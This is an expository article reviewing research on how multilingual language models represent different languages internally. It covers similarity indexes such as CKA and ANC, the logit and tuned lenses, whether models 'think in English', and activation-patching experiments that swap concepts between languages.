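Del and Fishel tried all the combinations on mBERT, comparing English with Estonian, Latvian, Lithuanian, Polish and French:

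| Vector for the sentence | PWCCA | SVCCA | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification token | Languages diverge | Converge | Converge |
| Average of all tokens | Converge, less clearly | Converge | Converge |

The languages diverged only when the classification token and PWCCA came together. Changing either one was enough to reverse the verdict.

Del and Fishel also found good reason to distrust the classification token. For each English sentence, they searched 10,000 candidates in the other language for the closest vector. Up to layer 4, the closest classification-token vector almost never belonged to the translation, and the vectors of unrelated sentences all pointed in nearly the same direction. In later layers, searching with this token was still about 30 percentage points less accurate than searching with the average of all token vectors. Singh and colleagues' downward curve therefore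 starts from a high similarity between vectors that carried very little information about the sentences.

But CKA isn't reliable either. In *Cross-lingual Similarity of Multilingual Representations Revisited* (2022), Del and Fishel trained three small XLM-R-style models on English, French, Estonian and Bulgarian. The models differed only in where they rescale their activations. After training on English examples of a reasoning task, all three scored 72% on the French version. In one of them, CKA between languages was close to zero from layer 6 upwards, and retraining that model from a different starting point gave the same result. Yet in those layers, more than half of the English sentences had their French translation as nearest neighbour, and PWCCA and SVCCA gave scores of 0.5 to 0.8. Del and Fishel suspect the cause is that CKA weights directions by their variance, which lets a few dominant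 directions determine the score. This failure seems to be unusual, since *How Do Multilingual Encoders Learn Cross-lingual Representation?* (2022) found a correlation above 0.9 between CKA and success at matching sentences.

Their replacement is average neuron-wise correlation (ANC). It takes each of the n numbers in the vector separately, correlates its values over the English sentences with its values over the French ones, and averages the sizes of the correlations:

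ANC = (1/n) Σ |corr(xᵢ, yᵢ)|

Average neuron-wise correlation (ANC) between languages peaked at about 0.7 in mBERT and XLM-R. It rose towards the middle layers and fell towards the last ones in every model tested, including decoder-only models of up to 7.5 billion parameters and a version of XLM-R with 10.7 billion.

### Subtracting each language's mean

All of these indexes remove each language's average before making comparisons. An invented example shows how much this matters. In each vector, the first number stands for meaning and the second for language.

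| | Original vector | After subtracting the language's mean |
|---|---|---|
| cat | (1, 3) | (1, 0) |
| tax | (−1, 3) | (−1, 0) |
| chat (cat) | (1, −3) | (1, 0) |
| impôt (tax) | (−1, −3) | (−1, 0) |

Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It runs from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction. For "cat" and "chat" it is (1 − 9)/10 = −0.8, and for "cat" and "tax" it is (−1 + 9)/10 = 0.8. By this measure, the model groups words by language rather than by meaning. The English mean is (0, 3) and the French mean is (0, −3). Subtracting each language's mean from its words changes the point from which we measure the angles, but not the model itself. After the subtraction, "cat" and "chat" score 1, and "cat" and "tax" score −1.

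If we swap the two French words, so that "chat" is at (−1, −3) and "impôt" at (1, −3), then after we subtract the means every word is opposite its translation, and the cosine of "cat" and "chat" is −1. CKA is still 1, because the swap rotates the French set by half a turn and rotations don't change CKA. (CKA is always 1 with only two distinct words per language, but rotating a set of thousands doesn't change it either.) Rotations don't change CCA, although they can change the weights in PWCCA. In the terms of the five claims, these indexes test whether two languages are alignable, not whether they are shared. Researchers developed them to compare separately trained networks, where there is no reason to expect the same neuron to have the same function.

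ANC comes closer to testing sharing, but it would also give the meaning coordinate in the swapped example a perfect score, because it ignores the sign of a correlation. Del and Fishel defend this by arguing that the next layer can undo a minus sign with a negative weight. That seems wrong for a single model, since the next layer applies the same weight to both languages. Nearest-neighbour matching doesn't have this problem.

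Chang, Tu and Bergen (2022), in *The Geometry of Multilingual Language Model Representations*, found something like the original example in XLM-R, on a much larger scale. XLM-R describes each token with 768 numbers. For each of 88 languages, they took about 262,000 token vectors and found the language's mean μ and the directions in which its vectors varied most. The median language needed 335 directions to cover most of the variation. They then erased everything else from the vectors of language A:

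x′ = μ_A + V_A V_Aᵀ(x − μ_A)

where the columns of V_A are the directions they kept. This did little harm to the model's predictions. Replacing both the mean and the directions with those of another language did a lot of harm. But when they borrowed only the directions and kept A's own mean, predictions in the middle layers were only moderately worse than with A's own directions. Most of the difference between languages in those layers was in the means.

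They also measured how much the spreads of two languages' representations differ after the means are removed. In layers 6 to 11, the average difference was no larger than the difference produced by rotating a language's own spread by five degrees, or stretching it by a factor of 1.6. For Spanish and Chinese in layer 8, the equivalent rotation was two degrees.

Chang and colleagues used separate web text for each language, not parallel sentences, so these results describe the overall shape of each language's cloud of vectors. Two clouds can have the same shape while the words inside them sit in different places, as in the swapped example, where both languages still lie along the same line. The sentence matching by Pires and colleagues does show that translations tend to land in corresponding places. Chang and colleagues also provide some evidence of this, because they found directions that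 separate nouns, verbs and adjectives in the same way across languages, even though the model's input doesn't label parts of speech.

The means also affect the model's output. In the example, adding the French mean minus the English mean, (0, −6), turns "cat" into (1, −3), the vector for "chat". Chang and colleagues added such differences to XLM-R's vectors, one layer at a time, and the model began to predict words from the target language. When they also projected the vectors onto the target language's directions, the share of predicted tokens in that language's vocabulary rose from 10% to 47%, and the share in the original language's vocabulary fell from 75% to 21%. The initial 10% came from tokens that both vocabularies contain. So later layers use the offset to determine the output language. Chang and colleagues counted which vocabulary each token belonged to, not whether it was the right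 word, so we don't know from this experiment whether the meaning survived.

Chang and colleagues warn that their sample probably makes languages look more alike than they are. Of the 88 languages, 52 are Indo-European, two are African and none is Native American.

### Languages that fit badly

An average over many languages can hide a few whose representations differ from the rest. Del and Fishel (2021) computed CKA similarity for all 378 pairs among 28 languages. In the middle layers of mBERT and XLM-R, most languages formed one group, but Urdu and Hindi, and possibly Swahili and Thai, were far from it.

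The most striking transfer result, from Urdu to Hindi, is evidence that mBERT doesn't rely on a shared script, but it is weak evidence for a code common to all languages. Urdu and Hindi are so close that their speakers largely understand each other in everyday conversation, and Del and Fishel's clustering put them together on a branch of their own. mBERT could therefore transfer what it learned from one to the other even if neither had much in common with the rest.

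German and English are related and both have plenty of training data, yet their representations match only in part by a strict standard. Mousi, Durrani and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Alignment in Shared Cross-lingual Spaces*, sorted the word vectors of each language into 600 clusters, such as a cluster of colours. They counted a German and an English cluster as matching if at least 80% of the words in one had a translation in the other. The highest share of matching clusters was 42%, in a version of mBERT trained further to find names. In mT5, an encoder-decoder model, the share before any further training was at most 20% in the encoder and under 3% in the decoder. A lower threshold would presumably raise these numbers, but the gap between encoder and decoder fits the idea that representations become more language-specific as a model generates text.

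Wilie, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2025), in *High-Dimensional Interlingual Representations of Large Language Models*, looked for such gaps in four LLMs of 7 to 9 billion parameters, using parallel sentences in 31 languages. By ANC, pairs of languages with plenty of training text were strongly correlated, and pairs that included one of 13 low-resource languages (Balinese, Banjar, Irish, Javanese, Minangkabau, Serbian, Sinhala, Sundanese, Tagalog, Telugu, Thai, Urdu and Yue Chinese) were less so. Languages from the same family or region also correlated more strongly. Yue was an exception among the low-resource languages, because Yue and Mandarin were among the most similar pairs in every model. Similarity to a language with plenty of training text may make up for having little text in the language itself.

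The team also introduced a measure called interlingual local overlap (ILO). For each sentence vector, it finds the ten nearest vectors among all the sentences in all the languages. A language's bridge score B is the share of its sentences whose neighbours include at least five other languages. Its reachability R is the share of the other languages that turn up as a neighbour of any of its sentences. ILO is the harmonic mean of the two:

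ILO = 2BR / (B + R)

Suppose 60% of the Irish sentences have neighbours from five or more languages, and the neighbours of all the Irish sentences together come from 24 of the other 30 languages. Then B is 0.6, R is 0.8, and ILO is about 0.69.

ILO has a serious weakness as a measure of shared meaning, because it doesn't depend on whether the neighbours are translations. A model that scattered its vectors at random would score close to 1, since the ten neighbours of a sentence would come from about eight other languages on average. Reachability is also easy to satisfy, because the roughly 1,000 sentences in each language have about 10,000 neighbours in total, and another language counts as reachable if just one of them belongs to it. A low ILO is good evidence that a language is represented separately from the others, but a high one needs support from a test that uses the translation pairs.

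Wilie and colleagues used ILO to study what happens when an LLM learns a task in one language. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on mathematical problems in English and tested it on problems in eleven languages:

| Correct answers (%) | Before training | All layers trained | First 12 layers frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengali | 11.6 | 6.4 | 20.4 |
| Swahili | 7.2 | 6.0 | 18.0 |
| Telugu | 0.0 | 2.4 | 16.4 |
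| German | 16.0 | 37.2 | 35.2 |
| Average of the ten languages other than English | 10.4 | 20.4 | 26.7 |

Ordinary training lowered ILO from about the fourth layer onwards, while freezing the early layers kept it at its old level. Wilie and colleagues conclude that preserving the overlap between languages is what helps transfer, but the results in the table could have other explanations. When all layers were trained, ILO fell but transfer still improved, with the average score in the other languages doubling. Freezing twelve layers also preserves everything else those layers do, including their ability to interpret Bengali or Telugu text at all. Wilie and colleagues also say that ILO doesn't predict how well a task will transfer.

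### Similar vectors and what the model does with them

Two vectors with a high similarity score can still have very different effects on a later layer. Suppose "cat" and "chat" have a third coordinate, so that after we subtract the means they are (1, 0, 0.01) and (1, 0, −0.01). Their cosine similarity is 0.9998, but a later layer that multiplies the third number by 1,000 produces 10 for one and −10 for the other. Conversely, a layer that uses only the first number gives the same output for the original "cat" and "chat", even though their cosine similarity is −0.8.

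Cross-lingual transfer is better evidence on this point, because a classifier that learned from English vectors and works on French ones must be using something the two have in common. But researchers usually train the whole model on the new task, not only the classifier, and this can create some of the similarity. Mousi and colleagues found that training on a task in some languages increased the number of matching clusters in other languages. Successful transfer after such training shows that the model can use a common representation for that task, but it is weaker evidence about how the model represented the languages before.

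Another approach is to choose the index that best predicts performance. *From Neurons to Semantics* (2025) proposes NeuronXA, an index that compares neurons. Its average correlations with task performance and with transfer were higher than those of CKA, SVCCA or ANC. But a language with more training text will probably have both better-aligned vectors and better scores, whether or not one causes the other, and an index can predict transfer very well for this reason alone.

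The nearest-neighbour tests show that, in the middle layers, much of what distinguishes one sentence from another lies in the same directions for many languages, once we remove each language's offset. Testing whether later layers use those directions in the same way for each language requires activation patching.

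## Whether multilingual models think in English

Most large language models learn mainly from English. English made up 89.7% of the training text for Meta's Llama-2 models, while German made up 0.17% and Chinese 0.13%. A model like this might represent French and Chinese sentences similarly because it turns both into English. People often say that such models "think in English", which can refer to either of two hypotheses.

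According to the pivot hypothesis, the model translates into English internally. Its middle layers represent English words, and its later layers translate those words into the output language. According to the concept hypothesis, the middle layers represent meanings that belong to no language, but English words are the easiest to read from those layers because training mostly required the model to turn meanings into English words.

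The pivot and concept hypotheses make different predictions. Spanish has separate verbs for French "savoir" and "connaître", while English has only "know". A model that translates from French to Spanish through English words should therefore tend to confuse the two verbs, but a model that goes through concepts need not. Damage to the English word in the middle layers should also spoil a Chinese output under the pivot hypothesis, but not under the concept hypothesis. Both hypotheses predict, however, that a search for words in the middle layers will find English ones.

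### The logit lens

The usual way to look for words is the logit lens. A model normally applies its unembedding matrix W_U only to the vector from the last layer. The logit lens applies it early, in three steps:

1. Take the activation h at one token position after some intermediate layer.
2. Rescale it with the model's final normalisation step.
3. Multiply it by W_U and turn the token scores into probabilities with softmax, as the model does at its last layer.

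In symbols, with h already rescaled,

p = softmax(W_U h)

Each token's score at a given layer is the dot product of the hidden state h with that token's row in the unembedding matrix W_U. Researchers call the language of the highest-scoring tokens the model's latent language at that layer.

An invented example shows why the lens can't separate the two hypotheses. Suppose each activation is a vector of three numbers: one for the meaning "flower", one for the output language (negative for English, positive for Chinese), and one for whether the prompt calls for Chinese. The row of W_U for "flower" is (3, −1, 0), and the row for its Chinese translation, "花", is (2, 1, 0). There are no other words, and we ignore the normalisation.

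| Activation | Score of "flower" | Score of "花" | Probability of "flower" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle layer, concept model: (2, 0, 5) | 6 | 4 | 88% |
| Middle layer, pivot model: (2, −2, 5) | 8 | 2 | 99.8% |
| Last layer, either model: (2, 3, 5) | 3 | 7 | 2% |

The concept model's language coordinate never takes an English value. The lens still favours "flower" because the English word's row responds more strongly to the meaning. A later layer then uses the third number, which the lens ignores, to move the activation towards Chinese.

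### English in the middle layers of Llama-2

Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, used the logit lens to test the idea on Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They designed prompts to have one obvious next word that clearly belonged to one language. In the translation task, the prompt gave four French words with their Chinese translations, then a fifth French word, such as "fleur", to translate. The second task was to repeat a Chinese word, and the third was to fill in the word missing from a description. The team used 139 Chinese words that were single tokens and had single-token English translations. They also used 104 German, 56 French and 115 Russian words, leaving out any that began with the same token as the English word.

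In the first half of the layers, neither the correct Chinese word nor its English counterpart had any noticeable probability. English then rose sharply around the middle and fell again, while Chinese grew slowly and took over in the last few layers. For translation into Chinese, the 70-billion-parameter model went through three phases:

| Layers | Entropy of the lens's probabilities | Favoured language | Token energy |
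|---|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | About 14 bits, nearly uniform | None | About 20% |
| 41–70 | 1–2 bits | English | About 20% |
| 71–80 | Low | Chinese | Rises to 30% |

Token energy measures how much of an activation affects the word scores at all. If u_t is the row of W_U for token t,

E² = (average of cos²(h, u_t) over all tokens) / (average of cos²(u_s, u_t) over all pairs of tokens)

A low value means that the activation points mostly in directions that the logit lens can't detect. Wendler and colleagues therefore proposed that Llama-2's middle layers work with concepts that lie closer to English words than to words in other languages, and rejected the conclusion that the model translates into English. In their view, English is a pivot "in a semantic, rather than a purely lexical, sense".

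Low token energy fits this account, but it doesn't rule out a literal pivot. An activation that represented the English word "flower" along with plenty of information about the context and task would also have low token energy.

Their repetition task suggests that the model's reliance on English depends partly on its vocabulary, and is smaller when the model has a single token for the whole word. When the model repeated Chinese words, the probability of Chinese rose alongside that of English, whereas in the other languages English rose first. All the Chinese words were single tokens, compared with 55% of the French, 43% of the German and 13% of the Russian words.

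### Evidence for and against a pivot

In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) argue that the middle layers are more English than Wendler and colleagues claim. They had four models write sentences in French, German, Dutch and Mandarin, and used the logit lens to check whether each word's English equivalent appeared in the intermediate layers. When Llama-3.1-70B continued a French sentence about a boat on a calm lake, "water", "lake" and "sun" appeared in those layers, but no English equivalents appeared for the grammatical words "du" and "le". The share of Mandarin words whose English equivalents appeared was 71% for Gemma-2-27B, 69% for Mixtral-8x22B, 55% for Llama-3.1-70B and 41% for Aya-23-35B, the model trained on the most languages.

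A model that composed an English sentence and then translated it would need English grammar as well as English content words. The absence of grammatical words fits better with a model that chooses content words in a space close to English and handles grammar in the output language.

Schut and colleagues also tried to change what the models wrote about. They computed a steering vector v for a topic by subtracting activations for contrasting text from activations for text on that topic, and added it while the model was writing:

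h ← h + γv

Here γ sets the strength. They used a second vector to keep the output in the intended language. Topic vectors computed from English text generally worked better than those from any other language, including the output language. The team argues that vectors from every language should work equally well if the space is truly universal.

Vectors from English text could work better even if the models don't think in English. These models handle English best, so English text may simply give a cleaner estimate of a direction that all the languages share. And if a vector from English text can change the topic of a Dutch sentence, the two languages must have a good deal in common at that layer. Schut and colleagues found that the vectors for one topic were fairly similar across languages but also had a language-specific part. They also blended the activations for the same fact in two languages,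 such as "the capital of Canada" and its Dutch equivalent. The models were about as accurate on the blends as on the two originals, which suggests that the languages share a representation of the fact, with an added part for the language. The models tended to answer the blended prompts in English, but this could come from a bias toward English output rather than from how they represent facts.

If English appears only because it dominates the training data, another dominant language should be able to replace it. *What Language Do Non-English-Centric Large Language Models Think in?* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with models specialised in Japanese, Chinese, French or Arabic. Two were Swallow, which is Llama-2 trained further on text that was 90% Japanese, and LLM-jp-3, which was trained from scratch on similar amounts of Japanese and English. When the models filled in missing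 Japanese words, the logit lens favoured English in Llama-2, Japanese in LLM-jp-3 and a mixture in Swallow.

When the models translated "préparation" from French to Chinese, Llama-2's intermediate layers favoured the beginning of the English word "prepare", while those of LLM-jp-3 favoured the Japanese word "準備" before switching to the Chinese "准备", even though the prompt contained no Japanese. Shared characters can't fully explain this, because the team chose words that Chinese and Japanese write differently. In LLM-jp-3, the favoured language tended to shift from one resembling the source to one resembling the target. English therefore has no special status, but the result doesn't show whether LLM-jp-3 translates through Japanese or represents concepts in a form from which Japanese words are easy to read.

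Zhong and colleagues also asked 49 questions whose answers depend on the country. Asked in Japanese for the official language of "our country", Llama-2 answered "English", while Swallow and LLM-jp-3 answered "Japanese". Llama-2 gave its answer in Japanese, but its assumption about which country was meant carried over from English. It could have learned that assumption from training text in which "our country" usually means the United States, without translating anything internally.

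Models trained on a more even mix of languages show a less uniform pattern. *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* (Trinley, Nakai and colleagues, 2025) compares Aya-23-8B with Llama-3.1-8B on word translation. When Aya translated from English to Chinese, several languages, including Japanese, had noticeable probability in layers 20 to 27 of 32. In Llama, English dominated until the last layers. The team cautions that English was still the strongest language in Aya. But English was also the source language in that example, so its presence in the middle layers is weak evidence of a pivot. Translations that don't involve English, such as Wendler and colleagues' French-to-Chinese prompts, are more informative.

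There is some behavioural evidence that models don't translate every question into English before answering. *When Language Shapes Thought* (2025) reports that GPT and Gemini models answered factual questions better in the original language than in English translation. If the models translated every question into English, a question already in English should be at least as easy, unless the translation supplied to them was poor. Studies of the models' internals give more mixed results. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* that predictions develop through the layers similarly across languages and broadly as they do in English, and they suggest an English-centred pathway. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) reports that languages share a space in the middle layers however much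 English dominates the training text.

### Three probes on the same activations

Much of this evidence depends on the logit lens, which has known faults. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, point out that using the lens is equivalent to deleting all the layers after the one being read. If the average contribution of those layers isn't zero, omitting it distorts every reading in the same direction. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens's average word probabilities differed from the model's real ones by 4 to 5 bits in most layers. By the same measure, the outputs of two Pythia models with 160 million and 12 billion parameters differ by only 0.0068 bits. Belrose and colleagues weren't studying languages, but if the lens had a constant bias towards English words, its readings would look the same as evidence of an English latent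 language.

Their remedy is the tuned lens, which adjusts the activation before applying W_U:

p = softmax(W_U (A h + b))

Each layer has its own matrix A and vector b, trained so that the result matches the model's final output as closely as possible. (The formula again leaves out the normalisation.) In the invented example, A could add 0.6 times the third number to the second. That turns (2, 0, 5) into (2, 3, 5), so the tuned lens gives "花" a probability of 98%, where the logit lens gave "flower" 88%. Wendler and colleagues avoided the tuned lens because it is trained to predict the final Chinese word and could therefore hide a real English stage.

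A third probe ignores words altogether. Shani and Basirat (2025), in *Language Dominance in Multilingual Large Language Models*, used Gaussian mixture models to compare activations across languages. The probe fits a bell-shaped distribution to the activations that sentences in each language produce at a given layer. If language k has mean μ_k and spread Σ_k, and N is the density of the distribution, the probability that it assigns to language k for a new activation h is

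q(k) = N(h; μ_k, Σ_k) / Σ_j N(h; μ_j, Σ_j)

where the sum in the denominator runs over all the candidate languages. Shani and Basirat found only weak signs that one language dominates the middle layers, affecting a fraction of the tokens.

Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, applied all three probes to the same activations, across up to 12 models and 27 languages. For tasks like Wendler and colleagues', where the correct word is known, they summed the probabilities of all tokens that could begin that word in each language. Ordinary sentences and exam questions have no single correct next word, so for these they had each lens generate a short continuation from an intermediate layer and used a separate classifier to identify its language.

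The probes disagreed systematically. On exam questions in ten languages other than English, they gave these results in the later layers:

| Probe | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | Which words the final step would choose from this activation | The most English |
| Tuned lens | Which words the model is heading towards | Mostly the language of the question |
| Gaussian mixture | Which language's typical activations this one resembles | More of the question's language and less English than the logit lens |

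The two probes' results differed most for models of middling multilingual ability. Between half and three-quarters of the way through Llama-3.1-8B, the logit lens still gave English a large share, while the Gaussian mixture already favoured the language of the question. A researcher's conclusion about whether this model thinks in English could therefore have depended on which probe they used.

The results also depend on the model. Bayazit and colleagues ranked the models by their accuracy on INCLUDE, the set of exam questions. In the table below, "confidence" is the probability the Gaussian mixture assigns to the most likely language, and a "switch" is a case where that language differs from the question's.

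| Model | INCLUDE accuracy | Logit lens, translation with known answers | Gaussian mixture, exam questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 27.7% | English often stays high, even when it is neither source nor target | Confidence drops early, then recovers; switches to English and to other languages |
| Aya-23-8B | 40.1% | Less English | Confidence drops early, then recovers; a temporary rise in switches to English |
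| Apertus-8B | 53.1% | Least English; the target language rises earlier | Low confidence until late layers; switches almost entirely to languages other than English |

The logit lens results alone suggest that English fades steadily as models become more multilingual, but the Gaussian mixture results don't show such a simple trend. OLMo-2-7B, which scored between Llama-2 and Aya on INCLUDE at 33.8%, had high confidence in nearly every layer, with no early mixing of languages.

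The Gaussian mixture also has a limitation, because it learns each language's distribution from activations grouped by input language. Suppose a model turned every French sentence into English by layer 15. The French and English training sentences would then produce the same distribution at that layer, and the probe would split its probability evenly between the two languages. A low English score is therefore poor evidence against a pivot. A high score for the language of the question does show that the activation still contains information about the source language, so it isn't language-free.

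Bayazit and colleagues also compared ten checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B and Apertus-8B, from about 210 billion to 4 trillion training tokens. In OLMo-2, the Gaussian mixture's confidence was high from the earliest checkpoint, while the decoding probe's rose over the first 20–30% of training. The decoding probe also increasingly assigned at least 60% probability to a language other than the text's, which remained rare for the Gaussian mixture. In Apertus, both probes changed sharply between about 20% and 40% of training, after which their confidence in the late layers reached about 0.9. Even so, the two probes seldom picked the same language for the same activation at any point in training, least often in Apertus, so high confidence in both is a poor sign that either is right.

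Further training to follow instructions made little difference, although the team had expected it to push the models towards English. The subject of the exam questions also mattered much less than the choice of model or probe.

Nobody can observe a latent language directly, so there is no correct answer to score the probes against. Bayazit and colleagues say their work "cannot adjudicate which (if any) best reflects internal computation" and conclude that each probe gives a partial view, which seems right. The tuned lens predicts the computation's final result, and the Gaussian mixture mostly detects traces of the input. Only the logit lens looks for English words directly in the activation, and it can find them even in a model that never uses them.

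### From readable English to English in use

If we can read English words from an activation, we need two more facts to conclude that the model is using English there. The activation has to contain something specific to English, beyond a meaning that English words express, and later layers have to depend on it. Only an intervention can establish that dependence.

Srivastav (2026) tested whether models depend on one direction that separates English from Chinese activations in *Steering the Language Axis*. When Qwen 3.5-2B responded to Chinese prompts, 89% of the characters it produced were Chinese. Srivastav then removed the direction by setting every activation to the average position along it. Doing this in an early or middle layer left the share of Chinese characters unchanged, while doing it in the last layer cut the share to 18% and shifted the output strongly towards English. The model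 therefore didn't need this direction in its middle layers to write Chinese. But the experiment measured only the script of the output, not whether the content was correct, and other directions may also carry information about language.

Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, used activation patching to separate language from content. They copied the activation at the last prompt position from a successful translation to a bad one. In Gemma-3-4B, an activation from a translation into English could switch the output to English from about layer 16 of 34, and one from an unrelated sentence worked just as well. The matching sentence's activation did better only from layer 17. For most other target languages, patching took effect later, around layers 22 to 24, and less reliably.

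They conclude that the model sets English as a default before the content appears and settles the real target language later. If the model literally pivoted through English, the early signal should contain English words for the later layers to translate, but it carries no particular words. However, the gap is only one layer, and the switch was more gradual in Llama-3.1-8B. The English signal also came from runs in which the task was to write English, so it may partly reflect that instruction rather than a default present in every run.

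A sharper test would keep the English word the same and change the meaning. French has "ongle" for a fingernail and "clou" for a metal nail, and Chinese also has two different words. Suppose the logit lens shows "nail" in the middle layers when a model translates either French word into Chinese. An experimenter could copy the middle-layer activation for "clou" into the run for "ongle". If later layers translate only the English word, the swap should make no difference. If they use the concept, the output should change from the Chinese for a fingernail to the Chinese for a metal nail. An unchanged output would be hard to interpret, however, because later layers can still get the meaning of "ongle" from earlier positions in the prompt. The experimenter would have to patch those positions as well.

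A change in the output would rule out a pivot through English words alone, but not one through English words with their senses attached. To test for the second kind, the experimenter could remove the difference between the English activation for a concept and the average activation for the same concept in several other languages. This should make the Chinese translation worse if the model pivots through English, but do little harm if it uses language-agnostic concepts. Both tests depend on changing a concept separately from its language, and Bayazit and colleagues note that earlier patching experiments have partly achieved this.

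## Swapping a concept from one language into another

Activation patching provides the most direct evidence on whether two languages' vectors are interchangeable. In this method, an experimenter copies an activation from a run on one prompt (the source) into a run on another (the target).

### One swap and four possible answers

Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, applied activation patching to word translation in Llama-2-7B. Each prompt gave five words with their translations and then a sixth word to translate. In their main example, the source prompt asks for the German word for "book" in Italian, and the target prompt asks for the French word for "lemon" in Chinese. They copied the activation at the last token, the quotation mark after which the answer should come. The model can then give four relevant answers:

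| Answer | Concept comes from | Output language comes from |
|---|---|---|
| "柠檬" (Chinese, "lemon") | Target prompt | Target prompt |
| "limone" (Italian, "lemon") | Target prompt | Source prompt |
| "书" (Chinese, "book") | Source prompt | Target prompt |
| "libro" (Italian, "book") | Source prompt | Source prompt |

The last position initially represents only a quotation mark and picks up information from earlier tokens as it passes through the layers. A patch at layer j overwrites whatever it has picked up so far, but later layers can still read the rest of the target prompt. If the copied activation already contains the output language but not yet the concept, the patch supplies Italian, later layers get "lemon" from the French word, and the answer is "limone". If the concept came first, patching at some layers would produce "书", the Chinese word for "book". If both arrived at the same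 layer, the answer would change directly from "柠檬" to "libro", and the experiment couldn't show whether the model stores them separately.

Across 200 pairs of prompts, patches at layers 0–11 mostly left the answer at "柠檬" (Chinese for "lemon"). Patches at layers 12–16 gave "limone" (Italian for "lemon"), and later patches gave "libro" (Italian for "book"). So the output language was set a few layers before the concept, and the team could change one without the other. In a control, the team replaced the source prompt with random words in random languages, so that there was no translation task to copy. Patches up to layer 11 still did not harm the translation. This helps explain why the early patches had no effect, since the activation at those layers seems to contain little more than the information that an answer belongs at that position.

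The "limone" stage was weaker in Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen-1.5-7B, which suggests that language and concept appear in overlapping layers in those models. The order may also depend on the task, since Dumas and colleagues mention a factual recall study by Constanza Fierro and others that found the opposite order.

To get the remaining answer, "书", Dumas and colleagues patched a different position, replacing the activations at the end of the French word for "lemon" with those of the German word for "book" from layer j onward. When j was 15 or lower, the model assigned a high probability to the Chinese word for "book". Patches that began later didn't work because information about the French word had already reached the prompt's last position.

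A German word's vectors therefore worked in place of a French word's, as interchangeability requires. But the swap resembles replacing the French word in the prompt with "Buch", which a model that can translate German could handle anyway. The swap could work without a language-agnostic code, because later layers might process the vectors as German, using mechanisms specific to German and Chinese.

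### Averaging a concept over several languages

Dumas and colleagues designed another test to rule this out. They replaced the French word's activations with the average of the activations for "book" from five prompts, whose input words were in German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian. If each activation is the sum of a concept part and a language part, then

average = z_book + (z_German + z_Dutch + z_Chinese + z_Spanish + z_Russian) / 5

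and the concept part survives intact. If the model instead has a separate, language-bound representation of "book" for each language, the average is a mixture that none of its pair-specific machinery was trained on, and translation should get worse.

Averaging the activations from several languages gave the correct Chinese word a higher probability than using the activations from a single language. The same happened in the five other models the team tested this way, including Llama-2-70B and Aya-23-8B. Averaging over five German-to-Italian prompts with different example words didn't help, so the gain came from using several languages. The team compares this to a majority vote, in which the other languages outweigh one where the model represents the word badly.

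The result fits a common concept representation well, but separate representations for each language might also explain it. Suppose "book" has its own direction in each of the five languages, all at right angles to one another, and each direction has its own route to Chinese. The average contains a fifth of each direction. If the routes are linear, each adds a fifth of the usual score for "书", so together they give the full score. Five separate routes can also act as a majority vote. A transformer's layers aren't linear, so this might not work in practice, but the test rules out separate routes only if they fail on weak or mixed input. Chinese was also one of the five input languages, so the average included the word the model had to produce. Leaving Chinese out would have shown how much of the gain came from including it.

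A further experiment avoids the second problem. The team averaged activations across languages and put them into a prompt that asked for a definition. A separate model then scored how closely the output matched dictionary definitions. For definitions in English and French, the averages didn't include any prompts in the language of the answer. The definitions still scored about as well as those from ordinary prompting, or better, and averages did slightly better than activations from one language.

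These experiments all used a list of 200 words for things that can be pictured, such as "book". Most such words have close counterparts in other languages. Dumas and colleagues say that more complex concepts might behave differently, and they didn't test words like the German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of being alone in the woods. We also don't know what would happen with the French "savoir" and "connaître", which English covers with the single verb "know".

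A single noun also has no internal structure. To translate "the dog bit the man", a model has to represent who bit whom, and that information may be spread over several token positions, so there may be no single activation to swap. The score measures only whether the model produces the right word, so it can miss anything else transferred with the concept. If the German activation carried the noun's grammatical gender, a Chinese answer wouldn't show it, because Chinese nouns have no gender.

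### From words to sentences

Besides sentence translation, Qian and Scherrer tested patching on reading comprehension. They chose multiple-choice questions that Gemma-3-4B answered correctly in one language and wrongly in another, and copied the activation after "Answer:" from the correct run into the wrong one. Accuracy was 22% when they patched layer 16 and 71% when they patched layer 17. When they used activations from unrelated questions, accuracy was about 26%, close to chance.

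This transfers something more complex than a noun, though perhaps not the passage's meaning. By layer 17, the activation may contain little more than the chosen letter, such as B, which means the same whatever the language of the question. At that layer, the patched runs gave the same letter as the source run 80% of the time, up from 30% one layer earlier.

Their translation experiments complicate the idea that a model settles the output language and then the concept. The layers at which each kind of information started to affect the output were:

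| | Gemma-3-4B | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of layers | 34 | 32 | 32 |
| Switch to English | 16 | 18 | 13 |
| Content | 17 | 19 | 14 |
| Choice between closely related languages | 24 | 28 | 24 |

The order already described for Gemma holds in all three models, and the choice between, for example, Swedish and Norwegian Nynorsk comes well after the content. This may be compatible with the "limone" result, because the early group in Gemma also included other well-resourced languages in Latin script, and Italian may be one of them.

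The patch rarely worked for closely related languages. It switched at most 12% of outputs when the two target languages were Nynorsk and Swedish, and 8% when they were Ukrainian and Russian, compared with 44% for Khmer and Chinese. A single swap at the last position therefore can't always change the output language. Qian and Scherrer point out that the missing information may be at other positions or spread over several layers.

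Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Language Representations Interact*, asked how far the languages themselves are separable. They took eight Germanic and Romance languages and computed a direction for each of the 28 pairs by averaging the differences between the output vectors of translated words. They then compared directions u and v with a rescaled dot product,

⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ Σ⁻¹ v

where Σ describes how the output vectors vary across the vocabulary. Dividing by it keeps the directions in which all words vary from dominating the result. A value near zero suggests that changing one property should leave the other alone.

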